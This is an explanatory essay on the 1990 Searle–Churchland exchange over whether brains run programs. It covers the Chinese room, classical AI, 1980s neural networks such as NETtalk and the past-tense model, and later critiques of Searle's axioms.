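# Connectionism and the 1990 Scientific American Exchange over Whether Brains Run Programs

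## The question put in 1990 and the terms it was put in

In January 1990, *Scientific American* (volume 262, number 1) ran two articles by philosophers on whether a computer could have a mind. John Searle (pages 26 to 31) presented an argument against computer minds that was by then ten years old. Paul and Patricia Churchland (pages 32 to 37) drew on connectionism, an approach that models thinking with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each side had seen the other's text, so both articles include rebuttals.

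Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, argues that a program only manipulates symbols by their shapes, which can never by itself supply the meanings that thoughts have. He holds that brains produce thoughts through their physical workings, and that anything else that thinks would need powers equal to theirs. Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, reply that Searle has assumed his conclusion. They also expect traditional programs to fail, but because such programs are poorly suited to the brain's tasks, and they think a machine organised more like a brain might succeed.

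Searle taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. He died on September 17, 2025, according to *John Searle (1932-2025)*, a memoir by Kuhn (2025), who made a television series on which Searle appeared. The news outlet Semafor reported on September 30, in *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), that he was 93 and that Berkeley had removed his emeritus status in 2019 over sexual harassment allegations. Semafor described his best-known argument as a case that AI could never be conscious. This common reading is stronger than what Searle wrote in 1990, when he said he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think.

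The Churchlands were both professors at the University of California, San Diego. Patricia worked mainly from neurobiology and Paul from neural network models, as Paul's former doctoral student Matthew Brown describes in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Paul had also argued that the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and desires belongs to a defective theory that science will show to be false, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Paul M. Churchland*. Someone who holds that view will not give much weight to a strong feeling about whether understanding is present, and Searle's argument relies on such a feeling.

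### Programs and what they can compute

Both sides use "program" to mean a finite set of exact rules for turning symbols into other symbols. In the 1930s, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea its simplest form with an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each with room for one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time and can move left or right. A table of rules determines the machine's next action from its current state and the symbol under the head. This table serves as the program, according to the entry *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

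Lawrence University's teaching page *The Turing machine tape* starts with a simple machine that determines whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of characters. The machine needs only two working states, A and B. It starts in A and, whatever digit it reads, moves one cell to the right and switches to the other state. On 0110 it goes from A to B, to A, to B and back to A, then stops at the blank cell after the last digit. Stopping in A means "even" and stopping in B means "odd". The programmer supplies the word "even", which does not appear in the machine's table of rules, and the same machine could equally well work out whether a lamp is off after someone has pressed its switch four times. Searle emphasizes that the symbols can stand for whatever the programmer or user likes.

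Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. This universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine's rules from its own tape and carries them out, much as an ordinary computer loads and runs a program.

Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is that any function a person could work out by rote in finite time can also be computed by applying a finite set of operations again and again to their own results. For example, 6 times 4 can be computed by starting from 0 and adding 6 four times, each time to the previous result. Nobody can prove the thesis formally, because "by rote" is an informal idea, but Churchland and Churchland note that many lines of evidence support it. Together with Turing's result, the thesis implies that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed function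 from inputs to outputs.

The founders of classical AI, which sought intelligence in explicit rules applied to structured symbols, naturally inferred that some function, however complicated, must describe how a person responds to her surroundings, and that a computer could therefore compute it. The inference requires that a rote procedure could compute this function, which the Churchlands only presume. It also leaves open how long the computer would take, which matters a good deal to the Churchlands' case.

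The Turing test fits this picture because it concerns only inputs and outputs. In the original version, a person types questions and remarks into a console and reads typed replies, and the machine passes if nobody can tell its replies from those of a real, intelligent person. Searle also states a version for single abilities, under which a computer can add if an expert cannot distinguish its performance at addition from that of someone who can add. Searle and the Churchlands all deny that passing the test is enough to establish a conscious mind.

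### Functionalism and the symbol system hypothesis

Some people expected a program to have a mind and not merely imitate one, partly because of functionalism. This is the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. *The Chinese Room Argument*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a mental state to a door stop, which can be a wedge, a brick or a heavy book, so long as it holds the door. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing and avoidance, so an extraterrestrial with no neurons could be in pain just as we are.

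Computational functionalists add that these roles are steps in processing information. On this view, a suitably programmed computer might have a mind, since it can go through the same steps. Critics objected that a large enough arrangement of water buckets could go through them too, and doubted that anyone would think the buckets felt pain.

Within AI, the leading statement came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture printed in 1976. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into larger structures called expressions, and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying expressions. Suppose a chess program stores the expression KING E1. When the king moves, a process replaces it with KING E2. In Newell and Simon's sense, the expression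 *designates* the king if the program can use it to move the piece or to play in ways that depend on where the piece stands. Another expression, CASTLE, might designate a process, and the program *interprets* that expression by carrying out the process.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any physical symbol system of adequate size can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical law, comparable to the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and said that it could be false.

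Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about intelligent action, so a person could accept it and still doubt that the system understands anything. Their definition of a symbol includes a link to things in the world, but when Searle says that computers only manipulate symbols, he means shapes that have no meaning until somebody gives them one.

### The Chinese room

Searle argues against a view he named strong AI, which holds that running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is by itself enough to have a mind. He has no objection to weak AI, the more modest view that computer models help us study the mind as they help us study weather or economics. He insists that strong AI claims more than that a programmed computer might be thinking. Its adherents must say that the computer *is* thinking, because on their view running the program is all there is to thinking.

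To test this, Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets full of Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols look like squiggles. He has a rule book in English for matching symbols with other symbols purely by shape. One rule might tell him to take a squiggle from basket number one and put it next to a squoggle from basket number two. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the book and hands other symbols back. He does not know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers. When asked for his favourite colour, he returns symbols that mean it is blue but he also likes green a lot.

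The rule book is the program, its writers are the programmers, the baskets are the data base and Searle is the computer. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he passes the Turing test for understanding Chinese, but he understands none of it. He could not learn it in the room either, because nothing there connects the symbols with their meanings. Searle concludes that if he does not understand Chinese just by running the program, no other digital computer does either, because computers also only manipulate symbols by rule. He then sets out this reasoning as a numbered argument based on the difference between syntax (the form of symbols) and semantics (their meaning).

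Searle had introduced the Chinese room ten years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), where he aimed it at a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. The 1980 version of the room copies this design. Searle receives three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call the script, the story and the questions, along with English rules for relating one batch to another. He also answers questions about stories in English, so that the reader can compare a case where he understands with one where he does not.

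Searle's 1990 argument leaves out Schank's batches and the English stories, and any program could take the place of the rule book. It also defines strong AI more narrowly. In 1980 strong AI included the further claim that the program explains how human beings understand, which Searle also attacked. The 1990 argument concerns only whether running a program is enough for a mind.

### Function, program, architecture and medium

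Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we distinguish four things that a machine's mind might depend on. The machine that sorts strings into even and odd illustrates all four on a small scale.

For a Turing machine that determines whether a string has an even or odd number of characters, the *input-output function* pairs each string with the right answer: 0110 with "even", 011 with "odd". The *program* is the set of rules that produces the pairing. One program switches between two states; another counts all the characters, divides by two and looks at the remainder. Nobody could tell from outside which was running. The *architecture* is the way the processing is organised. A Turing machine takes the characters one at a time. The same function could be computed by a tree of small units, with all the units in a layer working at once. Each unit takes two inputs from below and outputs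 "odd" if exactly one of them is "odd". For a string of eight characters, the Turing machine needs eight moves and the tree needs three layers. The *medium* is the material: silicon, water pipes, a clerk with a pencil or, in Searle's example, old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills.

According to Churchland and Churchland, classical AI treated a machine's physical medium and architecture as irrelevant. The medium did not matter because the program fixes which function a machine computes, whatever the machine is made of. The architecture did not matter because different architectures, running quite different programs, can compute the same function. On this account, the task was to find the function characteristic of intelligence and then the most efficient program for it, and researchers could leave the brain's own way of computing the function to biologists.

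This is fair to the general outlook but a little too sweeping. Newell and Simon state that their hypothesis makes "a specific architectural assertion", that an intelligent machine must be organised as a symbol system. They also remark that a symbol system with limited resources might as well be regarded as doing one thing at a time. So they cared about organisation at the level of symbols and expressions, but gave no such importance to the layout of the underlying hardware or whether it resembled nerve tissue.

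The Churchlands argue that architecture matters because classical programs did poorly, and above all slowly, at things animals do in an instant, such as recognising an object, while networks with many units working in parallel seemed well suited to them. They conclude that the classical machine has the wrong architecture for the job. This evidence concerns engineering performance. By Church's thesis, a serial machine could still compute the same function given enough time, and the speed of object recognition does not show whether architecture makes the difference between meaning and no meaning. The Churchlands are less strict about the medium, allowing that an artificial brain might use something other than biochemicals to the same ends.

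Searle argues that neither a better program nor a better architecture would give a computer a mind, because a serial machine can carry out any computation that a parallel one can. He thinks minds depend on the brain's *causal powers*, its physical capacity to cause mental states, and that anything else with a mind would need powers at least equivalent. He gives the example of an electric engine, which must deliver as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but need not burn petrol. Searle likewise does not require a mind to consist of neurons, and he calls the question whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs". A silicon device might have the required powers, but it would never have a mind merely because of the program it was running. Philosophers and neuroscientists still argue over the importance of the physical medium. In *Could AI become conscious?*, Mitchell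 (2026) disputes a *Nature* article by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who think consciousness extraordinarily unlikely in digital, silicon-based systems.

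## What neural networks of the 1980s did and why they changed the argument

### Why classical AI had stalled

By 1990, confidence in classical AI had fallen a long way. According to Churchland and Churchland, its early programs had solved algebra problems, played chess, proved theorems and held simple conversations, and they had kept improving as computers got faster and memories got larger. At the time, anyone who denied that such a machine might one day think seemed poorly informed.

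The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI in a 1972 book. He argued that its programs lacked the huge store of background knowledge that people rarely put into words, as well as people's ability to draw on the right part of it as circumstances change. Dreyfus accepted that some artificial system might think, but doubted that anyone could build one purely out of rules for manipulating symbols. Most AI researchers replied that he was complaining about the simplifications of a young field, and that bigger machines and better programs would overcome them.

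In the late 1970s and early 1980s, extra speed and memory began to improve AI programs less. Programs that recognised objects took far longer than an animal's visual system does, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Programmers also found it hard to write down everything a program needed to know, and the more they wrote down, the longer the program took to find the relevant facts. This was less of a problem for Schank's story program because its stories stayed close to familiar situations such as a meal in a restaurant. If a fire alarm goes off during the meal, a person thinks of the exits at once, but a program that searches all its stored facts takes too long to find the ones about exits. The shortcuts that programmers tried for finding relevant facts worked poorly.

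In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski add an argument from timing. People can recognise something they see in about half a second. Neurons need roughly 5 milliseconds for each step, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. A conventional program can do very little in 100 steps, which suggests that the brain does a great many things at once in each step.

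This history comes from critics of classical AI, but some of their opponents accepted parts of it. In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince defend symbols and rules at length, yet agree that rapid serial processing is a false picture of the brain and a bad way to handle vision.

### How a three-layer network works

The networks that the Churchlands had in mind consist of simple units in layers. Each unit has an activity level, usually a number between 0 and 1. The user sets the activities of the input units to represent, say, the letters of a word. These units connect to a middle layer of "hidden" units, which connect to the output units, where the user reads the answer. Every connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in the sending unit excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits the receiving unit.

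Each hidden or output unit does two things. It multiplies every incoming activity by the weight of its connection and adds up the results to get a weighted sum, E. It then applies an activation function, which turns E into the unit's own activity. A common choice is the S-shaped sigmoid function:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A sum of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1, and a large negative sum gives nearly 0. Hinton, a leading researcher on these networks, notes that such units are more like real neurons than units that simply switch on at a threshold, but they are still only a rough approximation. Units also have an adjustable threshold, which works like one more weight.

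Without a hidden layer, a network cannot compute some simple functions. The tree of units described earlier for sorting strings into even and odd needs a unit that outputs 1 ("odd") if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 ("even") otherwise. A single weighted-sum unit cannot do this. It must come on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must be large enough to push the sum over the threshold. When both inputs are 1, the sum is larger still, so the unit comes on when it should stay off. Two hidden units solve the problem. One, Any, comes on if at least one input is 1, and the other, Both, comes on only if both are. The output unit has a positive weight from Any and an equally strong negative weight from Both, so it comes on only when exactly one input is 1.

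A person can choose weights by hand for a network this small, but larger networks have to learn them from examples. Suppose a network for the same task starts with the arbitrary weights in the table below. The inputs are 1 and 0, so the right answer is 1. A working version would also need thresholds, which it would learn in the same way.

| Connection | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
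| Input 2 to hidden 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hidden 1 to output | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Hidden 2 to output | −0.50 | −0.46 |

In the forward pass, hidden unit 1 has a sum of 1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.40, and the sigmoid turns this into an activity of 0.60. Hidden unit 2 has a sum of −0.40 and an activity of 0.40. The output unit's sum is 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.40 × (−0.50) = 0.40, so its activity is 0.60, which is 0.40 too low.

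Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in 1986, works out how to change each weight to reduce this error. It starts at the output unit and multiplies the error by the slope of the sigmoid, which equals activity × (1 − activity), or 0.24 here. This gives an error signal of 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096. Each weight then changes by a simple rule:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

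With a learning rate of 1, the weight from hidden unit 1 to the output rises by 0.096 × 0.60, or about 0.06. The weight from hidden unit 2 rises by about 0.04.

The hidden units have no target activities, so the procedure calculates their error signals by sending the output's error signal backwards along the connections. For hidden unit 1, it multiplies the output's error signal, 0.096, by the old weight between the two units, 1.00, and by the hidden unit's slope, 0.24, to get 0.023. The weight from input 1 to hidden unit 1 therefore rises to 0.42. Hidden unit 2 has a negative connection to the output, so its error signal is negative and its weight from input 1 falls slightly. Input 2 was 0 and didn't affect the output, so its weights stay the same.

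With the new weights, the network's answer to the same question is 0.61 instead of 0.60. Training repeats this small correction many times across a set of examples, until the weights work reasonably well for all of them.

### Reading aloud and sorting echoes

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, one of the best-known networks of the decade, which was trained to turn written English into speech sounds. Commercial systems of the time used a large table of common and irregular words, plus pronunciation rules for the rest, but NETtalk had neither. It took in seven letters at a time and had to give the right sound for the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 adjustable weights, which started at small random values.

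Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained NETtalk on 1,024 words of a first-grade child's speech. Early on, the network gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it seemed to babble. After 10 passes through the text a listener could understand it, and after 50 it chose 95 per cent of the sounds correctly. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it chose 78 per cent correctly. In another test, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent on the 1,000 most common English words in a dictionary, compared with 82 per cent for a network with no hidden layer. The network with hidden units then scored 77 per cent on the full dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90 per cent after five training passes through it.

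These scores are for single sounds. If errors fell at random, a network that got 90 per cent of sounds right would pronounce only about half of all six-letter words perfectly. Still, NETtalk cannot have memorised the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network's weights held about 80,000 bits of information, while storing the dictionary would have taken nearly 2 million.

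NETtalk also illustrates distributed representation. Its input code is local, with one unit for each letter, but its output code is distributed, because each sound is a pattern over several units that stand for features such as the position of the tongue or lips. The patterns for *p* and *b* overlap because both sounds are stops, made by briefly blocking the air with the lips, and differ only in that *b* is voiced. Many of the trained network's mistakes were confusions between similar sounds, such as the *th* in "thesis" and the *th* in "these", which also differ only in voicing. Churchland and Sejnowski point out that whether a code is local or distributed depends on what we take it to represent. NETtalk's output code is distributed for sounds but local for features, since each output unit takes part in many sounds but stands for one feature.

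The network learned the code in its hidden layer without anyone specifying it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input, and that most units contributed to several letter-to-sound pairings. They averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 pairings and grouped the patterns by similarity, which separated vowels completely from consonants. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with quite different weights but nearly the same grouping.

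Spreading information out in this way makes a network tolerant of damage, whereas changing one character of a conventional program can stop it from running. Each unit in the network adds up many signals, so small errors in the weights partly cancel out. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight, and this had little effect on the network's performance even though the average magnitude of the weights was only about 0.8. Larger changes worsened its performance gradually, and it relearned much faster than it had learned the first time.

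The sonar experiment that Gorman and Sejnowski published in 1988 had a more practical aim, to tell echoes off a metal cylinder from echoes off a rock of similar shape. They had 208 echoes, each described by 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. When the training and test sets both covered the full range of angles, a network with 12 hidden units classified about 90 per cent of new echoes correctly, against 73 per cent with no hidden units. When they divided the echoes at random, its score was closer to 85 per cent, only slightly better than the 82.7 per cent they got by giving each echo the label of the most similar known one. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have heard things in the original sound that the 60 numbers left out.

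Both networks learned a useful skill that nobody had written down as rules, but neither experiment tested whether a network can understand anything. NETtalk pronounces "fire" without connecting the word to fires. Sejnowski and Rosenberg note that children, by contrast, learn to talk and know what many words mean before they learn to read.

### The past tense and the argument over rules

The experiment that caused the biggest argument was about the past tense of English verbs, and it preceded NETtalk by a year. English-speaking children often say "came" correctly at first, then start to say "comed", and later return to "came". They can also produce a past tense for an invented verb, such as "ricked" for "rick". Many psychologists took this as evidence that children learn a rule, "add *-ed*", and apply it too widely for a while.

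In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to get the same behaviour from a network that contained no such rule. They compared the idea to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule even though the wax contains no statement of it. The shape comes from balls of wax pressing on each other.

Their model was simpler than NETtalk and had no hidden layer. It had 460 input units for the sound of the verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel with a particular kind of consonant on either side. Training used an older method than backpropagation. If an output unit was wrongly off, the weights to it from all active input units went up by a fixed amount, and if it was wrongly on, they went down.

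Rumelhart and McClelland used a tiny network, with eight input units and eight output units, to show why this can lead to mistakes like "comed". Each input turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. After 20 rounds of training on the exception and a single regular pattern, the network handled both fairly well. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of these pushed the weights towards swapping, and after 10 rounds the network wrongly swapped the exception too. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right.

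The full model went through the same stages with real verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on 10 very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. For about 20 rounds of training after that, forms like "comed" were stronger than the correct forms, which then slowly recovered. On 86 verbs not used in training, the model got over 90 per cent of the sound features right, and it produced some correct irregular forms, such as "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling".

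Pinker and Prince criticize the model for failing on 24 of the 72 regular verbs in this final test. It gave no clear answer for six, including "jump" and "pump", and its answers for others included "membled" as the past tense of "mail". This count is a little harsh, because for 12 of the 24 the correct form was among the model's stronger answers, along with a wrong one. But adults do not hesitate over the past tense of "jump". Pinker and Prince think the model had trouble because it could not represent "any stem", and so could not apply a rule to a verb regardless of its sound. It had only learned links between particular sounds, so an unfamiliar combination could leave it without an answer.

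Pinker and Prince also object to how the model was trained. It began to make childlike mistakes exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 to about 80 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this jump by saying that children's vocabularies grow suddenly. But when Pinker and Prince checked records of children's speech, they found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the mistakes began.

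In reply, defenders of networks questioned whether people use a rule of this kind. McClelland and Patterson argue that a rule that applies equally to every stem should appear suddenly and ignore a verb's sound and meaning. They say that children learn the regular past tense gradually, and that both sound and meaning affect how people use it, as a network model would predict. Pinker and Prince had already sketched a system in which candidate rules gain strength with each example, which weakens the point about gradual learning. The effects of sound and meaning are harder for Pinker and Prince to explain. Other researchers gave the network a hidden layer and varied the mix of verbs more carefully.

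Pinker and Prince's evidence on children's vocabulary counts strongly against the 1986 model as an account of how children learn. It is much weaker evidence that networks in general cannot learn the past tense, because this model had no hidden layer and coded sounds in an unusual way. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut say it is unclear who won the debate, but that the model's main ideas have spread through much of the study of language.

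### What the Churchlands made of it

Churchland and Churchland saw such networks as a different way to compute. A network turns one list of activities, or vector, into another, and its weights determine which function it computes. Given examples, it can learn a function that nobody can specify. It keeps working when it loses some connections. Its knowledge is in the same weights that do the processing, so it applies the relevant knowledge as it processes the input, with no separate search. This last point is their answer to the problem Dreyfus had raised. They also expected parallel hardware to make networks very fast.

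The 1980s experiments supported some of these claims better than others. NETtalk clearly learned from examples and tolerated damage. The evidence for the claim about relevant knowledge was much weaker. NETtalk used the right knowledge about the letter *c*, but it processed only seven letters at a time, while Dreyfus was worried about people who might need anything they know at any moment. The networks had not shown much speed either, because researchers mostly simulated them on ordinary computers. NETtalk was a program written in C, and a network about half its size processed roughly two letters a second during training.

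The Churchlands thought networks were better than classical machines at only some tasks. They wrote that brains are very bad at tasks that need millions of quick, repeated calculations on a small input, and that classical machines will always be useful for these. Brains are better at what animals have to do, such as spotting a predator against a confusing background.

Networks changed the debate by dividing the people who thought machines could think. The Churchlands rejected classical AI's assumption that a machine's architecture doesn't matter. They could agree with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, and even that classical AI would fail, while still believing that machines could think.

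This was also a disagreement about how to study the mind. Many functionalists had reasoned that if the same mental state can occur in very different machines, the details of neurons will not help much in understanding it. Churchland and Sejnowski reply that explaining how a mental state works in one species is enough. They add that there are far too many ways to compute something for researchers to guess which one the brain uses, so researchers should use what they know about real brains to narrow the search.

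The Churchlands gave Searle a new target by claiming that networks do not work by following rules for symbols. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, agrees that this is the important difference, and suggests that Searle sometimes treats networks as conventional programs running in parallel. However, a network might be a new way of carrying out the old symbolic rules. Pinker and Prince call this view "implementational connectionism", and contrast it with "eliminative connectionism", on which the rules are at best a rough description of what the network does. The Churchlands' reply to Searle is much stronger if the eliminative view is right. Smolensky was already debating this issue with Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988.

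### From these networks to transformers

Most current language models are a later kind of neural network called a transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, learned in training, and includes information about the token's position. A step called attention then adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The model uses learned weights to compute three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all the earlier ones, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in those proportions and combines the total with the token's vector. In "The dog chased the cat because it", the vector for "it" might take a share of 0.7 from "dog" and 0.2 from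 "cat", and so carry mostly information about the dog. After attention, a small network with a hidden layer, much like the one described above, transforms each token's vector separately. Attention and this small network together make up one layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. From the final vector of the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, adds it to the text and runs again, producing its answer one token at a time. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in its training text.

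## Searle's argument that no program is sufficient for a mind

### Three axioms and a conclusion

Searle turns the Chinese room story into an argument with three premises, which he calls axioms. The first is "Computer programs are formal (syntactic)." It means that a program works on symbols without referring to what they mean, as the even-and-odd machine does.

The second axiom is "Human minds have mental contents (semantics)." Someone thinking about the last election may have words running through her head, but her thought is about the election only because of the meaning she attaches to them.

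The third axiom connects the other two: "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics." Syntax would be sufficient for semantics if anything with the right syntax had to have meanings, and constitutive of it if having meanings simply consisted in having the right syntax. Searle denies both. His conclusion 1 is "Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds", which he treats as another way of saying that strong AI is false.

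Searle says he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. He counts anything a computation can simulate as a computer. A computation can simulate a brain, at least at some level, so by that definition brains are computers, and brains think. He adds that this does not make thinking the same as manipulating symbols. He also leaves open whether only biological systems can think.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, argues that readers miss these limits because of the name "strong AI". Searle contrasts strong AI with weak AI, so a reader may assume that if strong AI is false, computers can only simulate thinking. But thinking might be something other than running a program, and some computers might do it anyway. Hauser believes that even pocket calculators really calculate. Searle himself encourages the assumption a little. He writes that the idea of computers giving off consciousness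 is scientifically "out of the question", though he adds that the Chinese room argument is not supposed to refute that idea.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Taken at face value, the axioms do not lead to the conclusion. Hauser puts the argument into simple logical form: all programs are formal, all minds have semantics, and not everything formal has semantics, so not all programs are minds. An argument about shapes with the same form shows what is wrong:

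- All squares are rectangles.
- All regular polygons have equal sides.
- Not all rectangles have equal sides.
- Therefore, not all squares are regular polygons.

The first three statements are true and the last is false. Some rectangles have unequal sides, but none of those are squares. Similarly, some formal things lack meaning, such as the uninterpreted formulas in a logic class, but all the right programs could still have meaning.

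Searle obviously intends axiom 3 to make the stronger claim that no formal property of any kind guarantees meaning. If being a certain program is a formal property, conclusion 1 follows. Hauser accepts that this version is valid but says that its first axiom is false. Strong AI is about running programs, since nobody thinks that a program sitting on a disk has a mind. The copy on the disk has exactly the same form as the running copy, so running must be more than a formal property. Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, reports a similar complaint from the philosopher John Haugeland, who says that no serious AI researcher thinks syntax alone is enough, because a real program must also be something that a physical machine can carry out.

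Searle could repair the argument by changing axiom 3 to state that running a program, on whatever hardware, does not guarantee meaning. This seems fair, since according to strong AI the choice of hardware does not matter. The argument is then valid, but it barely needs axiom 1, and axiom 3 is nearly the same as the conclusion, with "meaning" in place of "minds".

### Whether axiom 3 begs the question

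Churchland and Churchland make much the same point without the formal logic. They say that axiom 3 carries "90 percent of the weight" of conclusion 1 and that it begs the question against classical AI by assuming what is in dispute. Classical AI rested on the hypothesis that the right processing of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states people have. Anyone who takes that hypothesis seriously has no reason to accept axiom 3. The Churchlands allow that the axiom may be true, but they object that Searle cannot claim to know it, and they illustrate this with a parallel argument about light.

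Searle's argument rests mainly on axiom 3, which is fine if there is a separate reason to believe that axiom, but he is not very clear about what the reason is. He introduces the axiom as the point that the Chinese room demonstrated. Later he writes that we know "independently" that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, and that the Chinese room argument relies on this principle. If the room supports the axiom, then the axiom is only as secure as our judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but if the room argument relies on the axiom, then the axiom needs some other defence.

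Hauser points out that if the Chinese room thought experiment worked, it would make axiom 3 unnecessary. It would show that the right program can run without producing any meaning, and since minds have meanings, it would follow immediately that the right program is not enough for a mind. Hauser suspects that the thought experiment and the axiom each look stronger than they are, because a reader who doubts one assumes that the other has settled the matter.

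Searle also defends axiom 3 as a logical truth. He admits that he did not spend much time arguing for it, and says that at one level it is true by definition, since he uses "syntax" for elements with no meaning of their own and "semantics" for things that have meaning. These definitions guarantee that a symbol considered alone has no meaning. But strong AI is a claim about long and highly organised processes involving such symbols, and the definitions do not settle whether such a process could amount to understanding.

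In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer, 2009), the philosopher Michael Shaffer tries to show that axiom 3 cannot be a logical truth. He describes a possible world just like ours except that, under its laws of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In this world, a person with a fairly simple rule book might understand nothing, while a richer system understood a great deal. Shaffer sees no contradiction in this description, and he notes that many properties in our own world, such as the liquidity of water, emerge from simpler parts.

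Searle could reply that in Shaffer's world meaning comes from syntax together with a special law of nature, whereas axiom 3 is about syntax *by itself*. I think this reply protects the axiom but has a serious drawback.

If axiom 3 allows such a law, engineers in Shaffer's world could make minds just by writing the right programs, and we could find out only by experiment whether we live in that world.

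### Chinese, chess and the stock market

Searle's one argument for treating axiom 3 as a logical truth is that denying it leads to inconsistencies. If undetectable Chinese thinking were going on in the room, something would have to make it *Chinese* thinking. One might answer that the programmers spoke Chinese and designed the program to process it. But Searle imagines getting bored in the room and deciding to interpret the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window decides that they are stock market predictions. He says that people could assign an unlimited number of interpretations to the symbols, and concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

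John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought that Searle's claim about unlimited interpretations was accidentally testable. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) argues that the claim is false for any text of reasonable length.

McCarthy's main evidence comes from codebreaking. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for some other letter throughout the message. If Searle were right, such messages would often have several solutions, but an English message longer than about 20 letters generally has only one. McCarthy expects the required length to be greater for Chinese, but no more than a few hundred characters.

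A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. The cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, one for each way of matching the 26 letters of the alphabet to their substitutes. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits of information, but McCarthy estimates that a letter of written English carries only about one bit, because most strings of letters make no sense. Because of this 3.7-bit difference, each extra letter rules out about 12 of every 13 remaining keys. After 24 letters, only about one key is left.

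Reinterpreting whole words runs into the same trouble. Suppose someone reads a Chinese sentence as a stock-market prediction and takes the character for "dog" to mean IBM. He has to find meanings for the other characters that make the sentence work. The next time "dog" appears, it must mean IBM again, and the first sentence has already fixed the meanings of some of the characters around it. Before long, no choice of meanings makes sense. A word that appears only once is easy to reinterpret, but doing so will not turn a whole conversation into a forecast.

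McCarthy accepts that some language must exist in which the conversation is a stock-market prediction. However, its rules would almost certainly be as long as the conversation and would have to grow with it, so nobody could learn the language. He thinks children could not learn a real language either if what they hear had many equally good interpretations. He challenges Searle to take a page of Chinese conversation from a novel and invent a language in which it predicts the stock market.

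In a longer draft, McCarthy extends the argument from the text to the machine. He imagines a scientist who inspects the memory of a computer that converses in Chinese and works out which parts represent beliefs and goals. If this explains most of what the computer does, McCarthy thinks a very different explanation that works equally well is about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end.

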